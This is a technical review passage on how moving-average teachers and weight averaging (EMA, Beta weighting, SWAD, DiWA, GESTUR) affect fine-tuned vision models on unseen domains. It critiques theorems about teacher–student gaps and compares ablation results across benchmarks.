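*CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP for tests on unseen domains and on classes absent from training. They objected to the EMA because the pre-trained model's coefficient, m^t, tends to zero, so the final average retains almost nothing of that model. They wanted an average that gives extra weight to both ends of training, since the early versions retain more general knowledge and the late ones are better adapted to the task.

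Their Beta moving average weights each version by its position in the run. For a run of N steps, version k has the position x = (k + 0.5)/(N + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. Its unnormalised weight is the density of the Beta distribution at that point:

α(k) ∝ x^(β−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

The averaged model is Σ α(k) S(k) / Σ α(k), with both sums running from 0 to N. With β = 1, all versions have equal weight. Values of β below 1 give more weight to the two ends of the run, and values above 1 give more weight to the middle. Shu and colleagues use β = 0.5, which makes α(k) proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)).

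The program does not need to store all the versions. It keeps one averaged copy B and the running total A(t) = α(0) + … + α(t), and after each step it computes

B(t) = [A(t−1)/A(t)] × B(t−1) + [α(t)/A(t)] × S(t)

This is the EMA rule with a decay that changes during training. In a 5,000-step run, the decay is 0.63 at the first step, about 0.9997 halfway through and 0.994 at the last step. The developer must fix the length of the run, N, in advance because the positions depend on it.

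The table compares the final averages after 5,000 steps, the length of CLIPood's runs. The last column is the plain mean of all versions.

| Part of the run | EMA, m = 0.999 | Beta, β = 0.5 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 itself | 0.67% | 0.64% | 0.02% |
| First tenth, including θ0 | 1.1% | 20% | 10% |
| First half, including θ0 | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| Last tenth | 39% | 20% | 10% |

The EMA and the Beta average give practically the same weight to θ0 in a run of this length, although *CLIPood* bases its objection on that weight. The Beta average gives the student's early versions about 18 times as much weight as the EMA does. How much this protects pre-trained knowledge depends on how far the student moves early in training. CLIPood's learning rate starts at its highest value and falls along a cosine curve. If the student moved in a straight line at a speed proportional to the learning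 rate, it would cover a fifth of its total distance in the first tenth of training. The early versions would still be much closer to θ0 than the versions that dominate the EMA.

The two methods also weight θ0 differently in longer runs. At 15,000 steps, the Beta average still gives θ0 about 0.37% of the weight, over ten thousand times what the EMA gives it. Under the Beta average, this weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, while under the EMA it falls exponentially.

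### Why the pull of an EMA teacher fades

CLIPood uses its average only as the final model. When a teacher also acts on the student during training, the gap matters for another reason, and the theory in *TRACER* starts there. That theory is about self-distillation, not weight pulls.

When two sets of probabilities are close, the KL divergence between them grows roughly with the square of their difference. Its gradient, which pulls the student towards the teacher, is then roughly proportional to the difference. With an EMA teacher, this difference is a sum of the student's recent movements, with older movements weighted less. As the student converges, these movements shrink towards zero, and so do the difference and the pull. Only the task loss then guides the student at the end of training. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy under distribution shift is most fragile at this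 stage.

A fixed teacher would keep pulling, but at a cost. In their linearised model of CLIP, a student that distils from θ0 stops partway between θ0 and the best solution for the task. Their alternative is a teacher that moves but keeps the early versions of the student in its average. They call it a weighted moving average (WMA) teacher and define it as

ω(t) = α(t) / [α(0) + … + α(t)]

teacher(t) = (1 − ω(t)) × teacher(t−1) + ω(t) × student(t)

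For α they use the Beta weights with β = 0.5 at the positions (k + 0.5)/(N + 1). The average is therefore identical to CLIPood's, but using it to supply the student's targets throughout training is new. An EMA is a special case of the same definition, with α growing by a factor of 1/m at each step. An EMA with constant decay cannot favour both ends of a run, because its weights always rise towards the present.

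The WMA teacher's advantage does not come from θ0's share of the average, which drops much faster early in training than it does in an EMA with m = 0.999. In a 5,000-step run, θ0's share is 7% after 100 steps, against 90% for the EMA, and 2% after 1,000 steps, against 37%. The weight moves to other early versions of the student, which stay in the average because later versions enter it slowly.

### The persistence theorem

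Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that a WMA teacher can remain separated from the student at the end of a finite run. The theorem has two parts. The part about weights assumes that

- the run has a fixed length N, and θ0 has a positive weight ω₀ in the final average;
- the student moves along a single straight line from θ0 and never turns back, so that S(k) = θ0 + a(k)U, where U is a fixed direction of length 1 and the distances a(k) start at 0 and never decrease;
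- the student ends somewhere other than θ0.

Under these assumptions,

‖S(N) − teacher(N)‖ ≥ ω₀ × ‖S(N) − θ0‖ > 0

The gap equals the weighted sum of the distances a(N) − a(k) from each earlier version of the student to version N. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its first term, the one for θ0.

The part about the pull adds two assumptions. Near the student's final weights, the gradient of the distillation loss must be approximately a matrix F times the gap, and F must have a curvature of at least μ > 0 along U. Writing r for the error of this approximation, the pull then satisfies

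‖pull‖ ≥ μ ω₀ ‖S(N) − θ0‖ − ‖r‖

The theorem guarantees a non-zero pull only if ‖r‖ is smaller than the term before it.

The theorem's straight-line assumption is strong. Suppose a student starts at 0, goes to 2 and comes back to 1, and the teacher weights these three positions equally. The teacher is then also at 1, so the gap between them is zero even though the student has left its starting point. A network with millions of weights and noisy gradients does not move along a line, so the theorem describes an idealised path.

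The theorem also does not separate the WMA teacher from the EMA teacher, although the surrounding argument suggests that it does. Its proof assumes only that the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and include some weight on θ₀. A finite EMA meets these conditions with ω₀ = m^N, so the same lower bound applies to it. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compare a result for the WMA teacher after a finite run with a limit for the EMA teacher after an infinite one.

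At 5,000 steps, the bound slightly favours the EMA. With m = 0.999, the EMA gives θ0 a weight of m^N = 0.67%, while the Beta average gives it 0.64%. Their ImageNet runs last ten epochs of about 2,500 steps each. After those 25,000 steps, the Beta average gives θ0 a weight of 0.29% and the same EMA gives it about 10⁻¹¹, so the bound does separate them, but only for that decay. An EMA with a decay of 0.9998 would give θ0 about 0.67%, more than the Beta average does.

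The actual gap is much larger than the bound, since the bound discards every version of the student except θ0. If the student moves in a straight line, the gap follows directly from its speed. The table gives the gap at the end of training for three invented students, as a share of each student's total distance from θ0. The EMA uses m = 0.999 and the Beta average uses β = 0.5.

| Student's movement | EMA, 5,000 steps | Beta, 5,000 steps | EMA, 25,000 steps | Beta, 25,000 steps |
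|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 20% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Slows to zero along a cosine curve | 5% | 35% | 0.06% | 35% |
| Moves for 1,000 steps, then stops | 1% | 19% | practically zero | 8% |
| Lower bound from the theorem | 0.67% | 0.64% | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.29% |

The Beta average leaves a larger gap than the EMA in every case, so the general argument in *TRACER* is sounder than its theorem. The difference is greatest when the student slows down or stops, which is the situation the argument addresses. Matching the EMA's decay to the run's length narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. With m = 0.9998 over 25,000 steps, the EMA's gaps in the first two rows would be about 20% and 5%, compared with 50% and 35% for the Beta average. Measurements of the gap during real fine-tuning, which belong with the ablation experiments, are a better test.

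The theorem's second part relies on a quadratic approximation that is accurate only when the student and teacher are close, and its error r grows with the actual gap between them. At 25,000 steps, that gap may be a third or half of the student's distance from θ0, but the guaranteed term includes only 0.29% of that distance, so the approximation would have to be extremely good for the guarantee to apply.

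Asadollahzadeh and colleagues state that the persistence holds only for finite runs. If the student converges and training continues indefinitely, the WMA teacher normally converges to the same weights and its gap closes too. In the last case in the table, the Beta gap falls from 19% to 8% when the run becomes five times longer. Their other main result depends on the gap closing. They prove that, in the linearised model, student and teacher both reach the best solution for the task in all the directions that the fine-tuning images span. The only condition on the average is that the update weights ω(t) add up to infinity over an endless run. An EMA also meets this condition, because ω(t) = 1 − m at every step. In theory, both teachers therefore reach the same solution within those directions in the long run, and any advantage of the WMA teacher lies in how it behaves during a run of practical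 length.

### Whether the argument applies to GESTUR

The fading-pull argument depends on the pull being proportional to the gap. Lew and colleagues remove this proportionality by rescaling GESTUR's pull, so the gap sets only its direction. The following is an inference from the two update rules, and neither paper reports it as a result.

If the gap in the earlier two-weight example shrank from 0.5 to 0.005 while the task gradient kept its length, a distillation pull would become about a hundred times weaker, but GESTUR's would stay at 0.05 because the task gradient controls its size. The gradient for a single batch rarely vanishes at the end of fine-tuning. Gradients from different batches still point in different directions, so they can be sizeable even when they cancel on average. GESTUR's pull can therefore stay substantial after the student has settled, and the conclusion that an EMA's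 regularising effect must disappear does not apply to it.

The formula for the gap shows, however, that this persistence has limited value. GESTUR's pull points in the opposite direction to the fading sum of the student's recent movements. While the student moves steadily along a straight line, the pull points towards θ0 and slows the departure from the pre-trained weights. If the path bends, the pull points towards where the student was about a thousand steps ago, which may be a different direction from θ0. Once the student only jitters around a point, the teacher sits near that point and the pull holds the student there, however far the point is from θ0.

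The fading-pull argument therefore doesn't apply to the size of GESTUR's pull, but it still applies to the anchor, which drifts after the student. A Beta-weighted teacher would keep the anchor closer to the early weights, and GESTUR's rescaling would keep the pull from weakening as the gap between student and teacher closed. Neither paper tests the two together.

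## Theories of why averaged weights do better on unfamiliar data

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) is a study of how far careful tuning can take ordinary fine-tuning. It mentions three possible reasons why an EMA copy should recognise unfamiliar images better than the student does: averaging leads to flatter minima, acts like an ensemble of models, and pulls the model back towards its starting weights. Each idea has a formal theory behind it.

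### Flat minima

A network's training error changes with its weights. At a flat minimum the error stays low when the weights shift a little, and at a sharp one it rises steeply. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, extended the flatness argument of Izmailov and colleagues to unseen domains. They start from a robust loss, the worst training error within a distance γ of the weights θ:

L_γ(θ) = max L(θ + Δ) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ

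Here L is the average error on training images from the I source domains D_1 to D_I. Their first theorem bounds the error L_T on an unseen domain T. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_T(θ) < L_γ(θ) + (1/2I) × Σ Div(D_i, T) + C

Div(D_i, T) measures the distance between two domains as twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of images, so it lies between 0 and 2. C is a confidence term that shrinks as the number of training images grows. The proof assumes that the error lies between 0 and 1 and that the same rule assigns the correct labels in every domain. A second theorem bounds how far the weights with the lowest robust loss fall short of the best possible weights for T. The bound is the difference between the lowest robust loss and the lowest ordinary loss, plus similar distance and confidence terms.

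SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) aims for a flat region by averaging the student's weights equally over every training step between a chosen start and end. It chooses these two points using the validation loss, which is the error on held-out images from the source domains.

- The start is the first point at which the validation loss is the lowest of N_s successive values, counting its own.
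- The end is the first point from which N_e successive values all exceed r times the loss at the start.

Cha and colleagues used N_s = 3 and N_e = 6, with r at 1.2 or 1.3 depending on the dataset. If the validation losses are 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, and then rise slowly, averaging with r = 1.3 starts at the third value and ends at the eighth, which is the first of six consecutive losses above 0.39. Unlike an EMA, this average gives no weight to θ0 or to the steps before averaging starts.

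On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Cha and colleagues compared how much the loss changed when they moved the weights a fixed distance in random directions. The loss changed least for SWAD's weights in every comparison. In the same study, a plain EMA reached 85.5% accuracy on unseen domains against 85.3% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

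Furuta and Sato (2023), in *Seeking Flat Minima with Mean Teacher on Semi- and Weakly-Supervised Domain Generalization*, applied the bound to a teacher that takes part in training. They trained object detectors on labelled photographs and on unlabelled pictures in two artistic styles, using the teacher's predictions as labels for the unlabelled pictures. They treat the student as the minimiser of ordinary loss and the EMA teacher, which they expect to lie in a flatter region, as the minimiser of robust loss. They then use the difference between the student's and teacher's losses in place of the first part of the second theorem's bound. Training the student on the teacher's predictions reduces this difference, which should reduce the error on an unseen style.

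Furuta and Sato's experiments support their claim about averaging better than their claim about the bound. When the student was trained only on labelled photographs, with no influence from the teacher, the EMA copy raised the detection score from 50.5 to 55.5 on watercolours, from 34.5 to 38.0 on clip art and from 26.6 to 29.0 on comics. Adding the teacher's labels raised the scores by another one to two points, and also penalising differences between the copies' raw outputs brought them to 58.2, 43.3 and 32.2. Each addition also lowered the measured sharpness on both training and test domains. However, the argument assumes that the teacher's labels are accurate, which Furuta and Sato acknowledge is not always true. A small difference between the copies is also weak evidence of flatness, because a teacher with a very low decay would match its student even where the loss is sharp.

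One objection to these arguments is that flatness measured at a fixed radius depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled. Take a network with two weights that predicts v × B × x, and one training example with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The settings v = 1, B = 1 and v = 0.1, B = 10 give the same answer for every input, so they are equally good on every domain. But within a distance of 0.1, the worst squared error is about 0.02 for the first setting and 1.0 for the second. Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, allow the same exchange of scale between layers. Comparing the flatness of a student with that of its own average is fairly safe, since the two have nearly the same scale, but comparing different training methods is riskier.

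A more serious weakness of the bound is that it doesn't explain why averaging would help especially on unfamiliar data. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that averaging can lower the robust loss but doesn't change the distance between domains. The benefit of flatness in the bound is therefore the same whether the shift is large or absent. The bound is also too loose to be informative for photographs and sketches. The set of all photographs has a probability near 1 in one domain and near 0 in the other, so Div is close to 2 and the distance term is close to 1, which is already the largest possible error. The confidence term is also too large, since for a ResNet-50 and the 10,000 images of PACS, one part of it is about 50 even if γ is a third of the width of the whole weight space.

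Ramé and colleagues also tested flatness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that searches for weights whose neighbours also have low error. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of household objects in four styles, SAM found minima about as flat as averaging did, but was less accurate on the unseen style. Combining SAM with averaging gave the flattest minima but no further gain in accuracy.

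### Variance reduction

Ramé and colleagues explain averaging through its resemblance to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models so that their individual errors partly cancel. Let θ̄ be the mean of M sets of weights. For weights close to θ̄, the prediction of model k is approximately

f(θ_k) ≈ f(θ̄) + gradient × (θ_k − θ̄)

The differences θ_k − θ̄ add up to zero. The mean of the M predictions therefore equals the prediction of the averaged weights, apart from an error that grows with the square of the distance between them. Combining this with an older result about ensembles gives the expected squared error on an unseen domain:

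error = bias² + (1/M) × var + ((M − 1)/M) × cov + O(Δ̄²)

The first three terms are averages over the domain's images and describe what would happen if a developer repeated the training many times with different batches, settings and lengths.

- Bias is the difference between the correct answer and the mean prediction of all those runs.
- Variance (var) measures how much the prediction of a single run scatters around that mean.
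- Covariance (cov) measures how far two runs err from the mean in the same direction.
- Δ̄² is the expected squared distance between the average and the model farthest from it. Ramé and colleagues call this the locality term.

A single model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.09 has an error of 0.13. Averaging ten such models whose covariance is 0.03 lowers the error to 0.04 + 0.009 + 0.027 = 0.076. If all ten make identical predictions, the covariance is also 0.09 and the error stays at 0.13.

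Averaging should therefore help when variance causes most of the error. Ramé and colleagues link variance to diversity shift, where the images change but their correct labels do not, as between photographs and cartoons. They prove that variance on an unseen domain grows with a measure of that domain's distance from the training images, assuming that the network is so wide that it behaves like a fixed kernel method and that different training images have little similarity to one another. Under correlation shift, the relation between images and labels changes, for instance when a colour that went with one group of digits in training goes with the other group in testing. Every run learns the same misleading rule, so the error is bias, which averaging cannot remove. Ramé and colleagues report this failure on digits coloured in this way.

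Their own analysis implies that averaging cannot remove all of the error on photographs either. Besides correlation shift, the bias includes a term for images entirely outside the training domains, as photographs are when the model is trained on cartoons and sketches. In the earlier linear example of feature distortion, every full fine-tuning run from the same start gives the second coordinate a weight of 0.79 instead of 1, so their average does too. Because every run shares this distortion, it is bias, which averaging does not reduce under the variance theory.

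The formula also fits an EMA teacher only loosely. It requires the M models to come from the same distribution, which is false for successive steps of one run. Ramé and colleagues solve this by putting the steps in random order, which leaves an equally weighted mean unchanged. An EMA weights its versions unequally, so this solution does not apply to it. Versions from a single run are also alike, which keeps the covariance high. Ramé and colleagues therefore propose DiWA, which averages the final weights of separate fine-tuning runs. They ranked 60 sets of weights from separate runs and 60 from a single good run, then averaged more and more of each. The mean of the separate runs gradually became better than the single-run mean on the unseen style.

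Separate runs bring the risk that their weights cannot be averaged at all. Two tiny networks show why. Each has two ReLU units:

- Network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x.
- Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, and it also equals x.

Networks A and B both perform their task perfectly, but each weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other. Averaging their weights gives zero everywhere, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The straight line between their weights therefore passes through networks that perform badly. If the error stays low all along such a line, the two sets of weights have linear mode connectivity.

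Models fine-tuned from the same θ0 can usually be averaged without doing worse because their units keep the same order. Ramé and colleagues found that the models must also share a starting point for the new last layer and differ only moderately in settings such as the learning rate. Otherwise, the average could do worse than the individual models. Averaging works best when the models make different errors but have similar weights, and these two conditions conflict. An EMA teacher averages models whose weights are similar, but their errors tend to be similar too.

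### Geometry

In the variance theory, θ0 serves only as a common starting point. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues ask which parts of the pre-trained knowledge survive fine-tuning. In their linearised version of CLIP, the image network is a single matrix W, which starts at W0. The text network is frozen and turns each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. The fine-tuning images form the columns of a matrix X. Each image's target is n times its own caption's embedding minus the sum of all n caption embeddings. These targets form the columns of a matrix Y, and fine-tuning minimises ½‖WX − Y‖².

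Let P be the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning images span, so that I − P picks out whatever lies at right angles to all of them. Let W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, be the smallest matrix that fits the task as well as possible. Gradient descent from W0 then ends at one of these solutions, depending on the method:

- Plain fine-tuning: W = W0(I − P) + W*
- L2-SP, with penalty (λ/2)‖W − W0‖²: W = (YXᵀ + λW0)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹
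- Static self-distillation, with penalty (λ/2)‖WX − W0X‖²: W = W0(I − P) + [λ/(1 + λ)] W0P + [1/(1 + λ)] W*

Plain fine-tuning and static self-distillation, which uses θ0 as a permanent teacher, both change what the pre-trained model had learned only along the directions of the fine-tuning images. Plain fine-tuning overwrites everything along those directions, while static self-distillation mixes old and new.

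In the formula given by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, L2-SP, like self-distillation, leaves a direction u unchanged if it is at right angles to all the images, since Xᵀu = 0 gives Wu = W0u. This contradicts their description of L2-SP as blending old and new in every direction. The two methods differ within the span of the images. If s is the strength of a direction in the data (an eigenvalue of XXᵀ), L2-SP keeps a share λ/(s + λ) of the old response there, while self-distillation keeps λ/(1 + λ) whatever the strength. L2-SP therefore protects a direction more when the fine-tuning images contain little of it.

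The example model has two input coordinates, one output and pre-trained weights of (1, 1). The only fine-tuning image is (2, 0), with a target of 6. The data direction is the first coordinate, with s = 4. The best fit sets the first weight to 3. With λ = 1, the methods give the following results.

| Method | Final weights | Output for the training image (2, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) |
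|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| L2-SP | (2.6, 1) | 5.2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Static self-distillation | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Every method keeps the pre-trained answer for the unseen input (0, 1), which is at right angles to the training data. The input (1, 1) shares a direction with the training image, so its answer changes. If its pre-trained answer of 2 was correct, self-distillation adds the least error, but it also fits the training image worst.

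Asadollahzadeh and colleagues call this misfit anchor bias. Their convergence theorem for moving teachers, mentioned earlier, shows how it disappears. In their model, the student trains to completion against the current teacher in each round t, after which the teacher takes in a share ω(t) of the student. Let E(t) be the difference between the teacher and W* within the image directions. Then

E(t) = (1 − ω(t)/(1 + λ)) × E(t − 1)

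and the student's own difference from W* in round t is λ/(1 + λ) × E(t − 1). Both shrink to zero if the shares ω(t) add up to infinity. With λ = 1 and ω = 0.5 in the example, the student's first weight is 2 after one round, exactly as with static self-distillation. It then goes to 2.25 and 2.44 and eventually to 3.

This endpoint is the solution of plain fine-tuning. In the model, the bias that the theorem removes is the pre-trained knowledge that remained along the image directions, so a fully converged moving teacher would answer 4 for the input (1, 1), like a model trained without a teacher. Any protection has to come from stopping before convergence. With λ = 1, an EMA with a decay of 0.999 and the Beta average both leave about 8% of the teacher's initial difference after 5,000 rounds. After 25,000 rounds, the EMA leaves practically nothing and the Beta average leaves about 6%.

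A small experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues shows an effect their theory does not predict. They pre-trained a small transformer on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour was a misleading clue, red for 0 to 4 and blue for 5 to 9 in 95% of cases. Plain fine-tuning lost 37.9% of the original accuracy, L2-SP lost 13.6%, a fixed teacher 1.8% and a moving teacher 0.1%. In the linearised model, a moving teacher can never preserve more than a fixed one at the same λ, because the student starts at the fixed teacher's solution and moves away from W0. The moving teacher's small advantage in the experiment must therefore have another source.

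The simplifications leave out the softmax in the real loss and the many layers of the real image network, whose features change during training. Freezing the text network is a more serious simplification, because the full method trains it. The text network acts as CLIP's last layer, so training it allows the damage seen in the feature-distortion example and removes the guarantee for directions at right angles to the data.

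Those directions may also be very few. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. If pixels were the inputs to W, the images would almost certainly span every direction, I − P would be zero, and plain fine-tuning would preserve nothing. How strongly each direction appears in the data would then matter, and L2-SP is the method that takes this into account. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues checked preservation directly and found that their method's features stayed very similar to the pre-trained ones in every layer. However, they measured this on ImageNet validation images, which resemble the fine-tuning data, so the result is only weak evidence about other directions.

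### Predictions that separate the theories

The three theories agree that averaging should help on a new style of image. They part ways in more unusual experiments.

| Experiment | Flatness | Variance | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use SAM instead of averaging | About the same gain | Little gain | No clear prediction |
| Average separate runs instead of steps from one run | No clear prediction | Larger gain | No clear prediction |
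| Leave the early steps out of the average | Little change | Little change | Smaller gain |
| Test on a shift where every run has learned the same shortcut but θ0 has not | No clear prediction | No gain | Gain from staying near θ0 |

The results with SAM and with separate runs support the variance theory. So does SWAD, which leaves out the early steps and still clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning in the benchmarks of Cha and colleagues. An average can therefore help without containing θ0, though the models being averaged still keep much of what they learned in pre-training. The two experiments with coloured digits fit the last row, since averaging ordinary runs failed and distillation from a teacher succeeded. But the comparison isn't fair, because Ramé and colleagues reversed the colours at test time, while Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested on digits without colour.

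The theories also disagree about what a small gap between teacher and student means. Furuta and Sato take it as a sign that training has reached a flat region, while Asadollahzadeh and colleagues take it to mean that the teacher has stopped constraining the student. Varying the decay would help distinguish these explanations, because a lower decay narrows the gap without making the region any flatter.

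## Ablation experiments on which part of the method does the work

An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a method and keeps the rest. GESTUR has two parts that could raise accuracy on unseen domains: the averaging that produces the teacher, and the pull that holds the student back. In 2023 Lew and colleagues tried to separate their effects by testing both the student and the teacher at the end of training. The teacher has the benefit of both parts because it averages successive versions of the student, all trained under the pull, while the student has the benefit of the pull alone.

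They used PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and TerraIncognita, four collections of labelled pictures that are each divided into four domains. VLCS has five kinds of object from four sets of photographs, and TerraIncognita has wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in four places. They trained each model on three domains of a collection and tested it on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. The table gives the average accuracy over the four collections, in percent.

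| Final model | ResNet-50 | CLIP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| Pull without averaging (GESTUR's student) | 69.0 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| Averaging without a pull (SMA, from another study) | 71.7 | 74.6 | 79.5 |
| Averaging and pull (GESTUR's teacher) | 72.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 |

With ResNet-50, the student did no better than plain fine-tuning, so the teacher's gain of 3.4 points must have come mainly from averaging. With the two more broadly pre-trained models, the student was better than plain fine-tuning by 9.8 points for CLIP and 4.5 for SWAG, and the teacher was better than the student by another 4.6 and 3.8 points. Averaging therefore seems to help all three models, while the pull seems to help only the strong ones.

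The experiment lacks an ordinary fine-tuning run with an EMA and no pull. Setting λ to zero would have supplied one, but the smallest λ that Lew and colleagues tried was 0.01. They also never varied the decay, so they did not test how much the teacher's memory matters. The nearest substitute for the missing run is SMA (simple moving average), an earlier method that averages an ordinary run with equal weights. The SMA scores that Lew and colleagues list come from the paper that proposed it. SWAD, the other averaging method in their comparison, scores 72.0, 73.3 and 78.1 on the same four collections.

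The pull adds about 1.0 point over SMA with ResNet-50, 5.1 with CLIP and 1.7 with SWAG. These differences are rough because the studies used different settings, but they are consistent with the student's scores on where the pull matters. The gains from the pull and from averaging also overlap. With CLIP, the pull alone adds 9.8 points and averaging alone adds 9.3, but together they add only 14.4.

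The baseline in the CLIP column is also a problem. Lew and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning scores from earlier papers, and the one for CLIP on TerraIncognita is only 35.3%. Shu and colleagues, also in 2023, fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same architecture, but they started the last layer from the class captions instead of random numbers and used a learning rate between a tenth and a fifth of GESTUR's. This plain fine-tuning scored 60.9% on TerraIncognita and averaged 80.8% over the four collections, slightly more than GESTUR's teacher. Much of the pull's benefit with CLIP may therefore come from preventing damage that gentler fine-tuning avoids.

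### The strength of the pull

Lew and colleagues tested each pre-trained model with four values of λ, the strength of the pull relative to the task gradient. The table shows the teacher's accuracy on unseen domains for the two collections where the results differ most.

| Collection and model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 73.4 |
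| PACS, CLIP | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| PACS, SWAG | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| TerraIncognita, ResNet-50 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 31.2 |
| TerraIncognita, CLIP | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| TerraIncognita, SWAG | 57.6 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 54.9 |

On PACS, a stronger pull helped SWAG but lowered ResNet-50's score by almost 15 points. Lew and colleagues conclude that a model with more pre-training data is a better guide to unseen domains and should have more influence on the student.

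The results on TerraIncognita fit this conclusion less well. The strongest pull lowered ResNet-50's score by 20 points, leaving it far below the 47.8% of plain fine-tuning. But it also hurt the two broadly pre-trained models, with CLIP falling 13.4 points below its best score and SWAG 7.2 points below its own.

The best λ seems to depend at least as much on the pre-trained model's zero-shot accuracy on the task as on the size of its pre-training set. Without any fine-tuning, CLIP classifies 96.8% of PACS images correctly, 83.0% of OfficeHome and 81.7% of VLCS, but only 31.3% of TerraIncognita. Its best λ was 0.5 on OfficeHome, 0.1 on PACS and VLCS, and 0.05 on TerraIncognita. A large λ slows the student's move away from θ0, which helps only if θ0 is already close to a good solution. The three models also differ in architecture and pre-training objective, so the sweep does not isolate the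 effect of the amount of data.

A developer without images from the unseen domain cannot pick the best λ from such a table. Lew and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on held-out source images. With CLIP and SWAG, the chosen value was weaker than the best one in five of eight cases, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 point. It is not surprising that this method favours a weak pull, because accuracy on source images does not measure how well the model preserves knowledge about other domains.

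### What GESTUR changes during training

Lew and colleagues present the pull as a correction to gradients that favour the source domains, and they checked this by counting gradient conflicts. At every step they computed one gradient from a batch of source images and another from a batch of unseen images, which they used only for this measurement. They counted a conflict when the angle between the two gradients exceeded 90 degrees, the criterion GS-EMA also uses.

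With ResNet-50, the gradients on the source domains and the unseen domain conflicted at 30.4% of steps in plain fine-tuning and 26.9% in GESTUR. The share fell from 38.6% to 30.5% with CLIP and from 34.7% to 24.9% with SWAG. Even in plain fine-tuning, most steps on the source domains also help a little on the unseen one, whereas unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time.

The drop in conflicts fits the explanation, but the counts predict accuracy poorly. With ResNet-50 on OfficeHome, conflicts became slightly more frequent (20.3% to 21.0%) and the student did worse than plain fine-tuning, which Lew and colleagues cite in support of their account. But on TerraIncognita, conflicts became less frequent (35.4% to 30.7%) and the student still lost 2.2 points. The counts also don't reflect how large the gradients are. Counting conflicts for the task gradient plus the pull would test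 the correction more directly than using the task gradient alone, but it is unclear which of the two GESTUR's count uses.

Lew and colleagues also examined the teacher's features with a linear probe. They fine-tuned on the source domains, froze the teacher's feature extractor, and fitted a new last layer on labelled images from the unseen domain. They then fitted another last layer on the untouched pre-trained extractor, using the same images. With CLIP, the teacher's features scored 91.6% on average and the pre-trained ones 89.9%. With SWAG, the scores were 92.0% and 91.2%.

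Fine-tuning therefore added task information that carries over to the unseen domain. The probe does not show that GESTUR is responsible, because the comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning and the student, either of which might have scored just as well.

The probe results also hint that much of the remaining error comes from the last layer. On TerraIncognita, a new last layer on the CLIP teacher's features reaches 88.3%, whereas the teacher's own last layer, trained only on the source domains, reaches 55.7%. The new layer had the advantage of training on pictures from the same place, but the features evidently still contain much more than the original last layer can use. Mai and colleagues found something similar for missing classes.

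With ResNet-50, Lew and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. The teacher scored 98.2% on PACS, against 97.4% for plain fine-tuning, and 84.8% on OfficeHome, against 82.9%. These gains were smaller than those on the unseen domains (3.8 and 3.5 points) because plain fine-tuning made fewer errors on the source domains to begin with. On PACS, the teacher made 31% fewer errors than plain fine-tuning on source domains and 24% fewer on unseen ones. On OfficeHome, it made 11% fewer on both.

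On these two collections, GESTUR's teacher with ResNet-50 is better on both source and unseen domains, with no sign of special protection against distribution shift. On TerraIncognita, by contrast, the teacher lost 0.8 points on the source domains and gained 3.5 on the unseen ones. The student did worse than plain fine-tuning on the source domains of all three collections, by 2.8 points on TerraIncognita, so with this model the pull made the task harder to learn and brought little benefit.

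Lew and colleagues added SWAD's averaging to GESTUR. Average accuracy over the four collections went from 72.6% to 72.7% with ResNet-50, from 79.7% to 79.6% with CLIP, and from 81.2% to 81.0% with SWAG. They suggest that GESTUR's EMA already reaches the flat region that SWAD is designed to find. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of averaging have the same effect, but that effect could instead be variance reduction, because a second average would be just as redundant if the first had already cancelled most of the variance.

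### Averages that leave training alone

The cleanest way to test averaging is to keep the average outside the training loop, because the student then trains identically with or without it. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) trained image classifiers from random weights on three small-image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They kept five EMAs with different decays during each run and chose the settings on held-out images.

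The EMA was more accurate than the student throughout training, by a large margin in the first epochs. In the CIFAR-100 example, the EMA's accuracy peaked at epoch 150, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and then fell. As the learning rate approached zero, the student's weights stopped changing and the EMA converged to them. The algebra predicts this convergence, which here reduced accuracy even on ordinary test images. With early stopping, the EMA was 0.4 to 1.9 points more accurate than the fully trained student.

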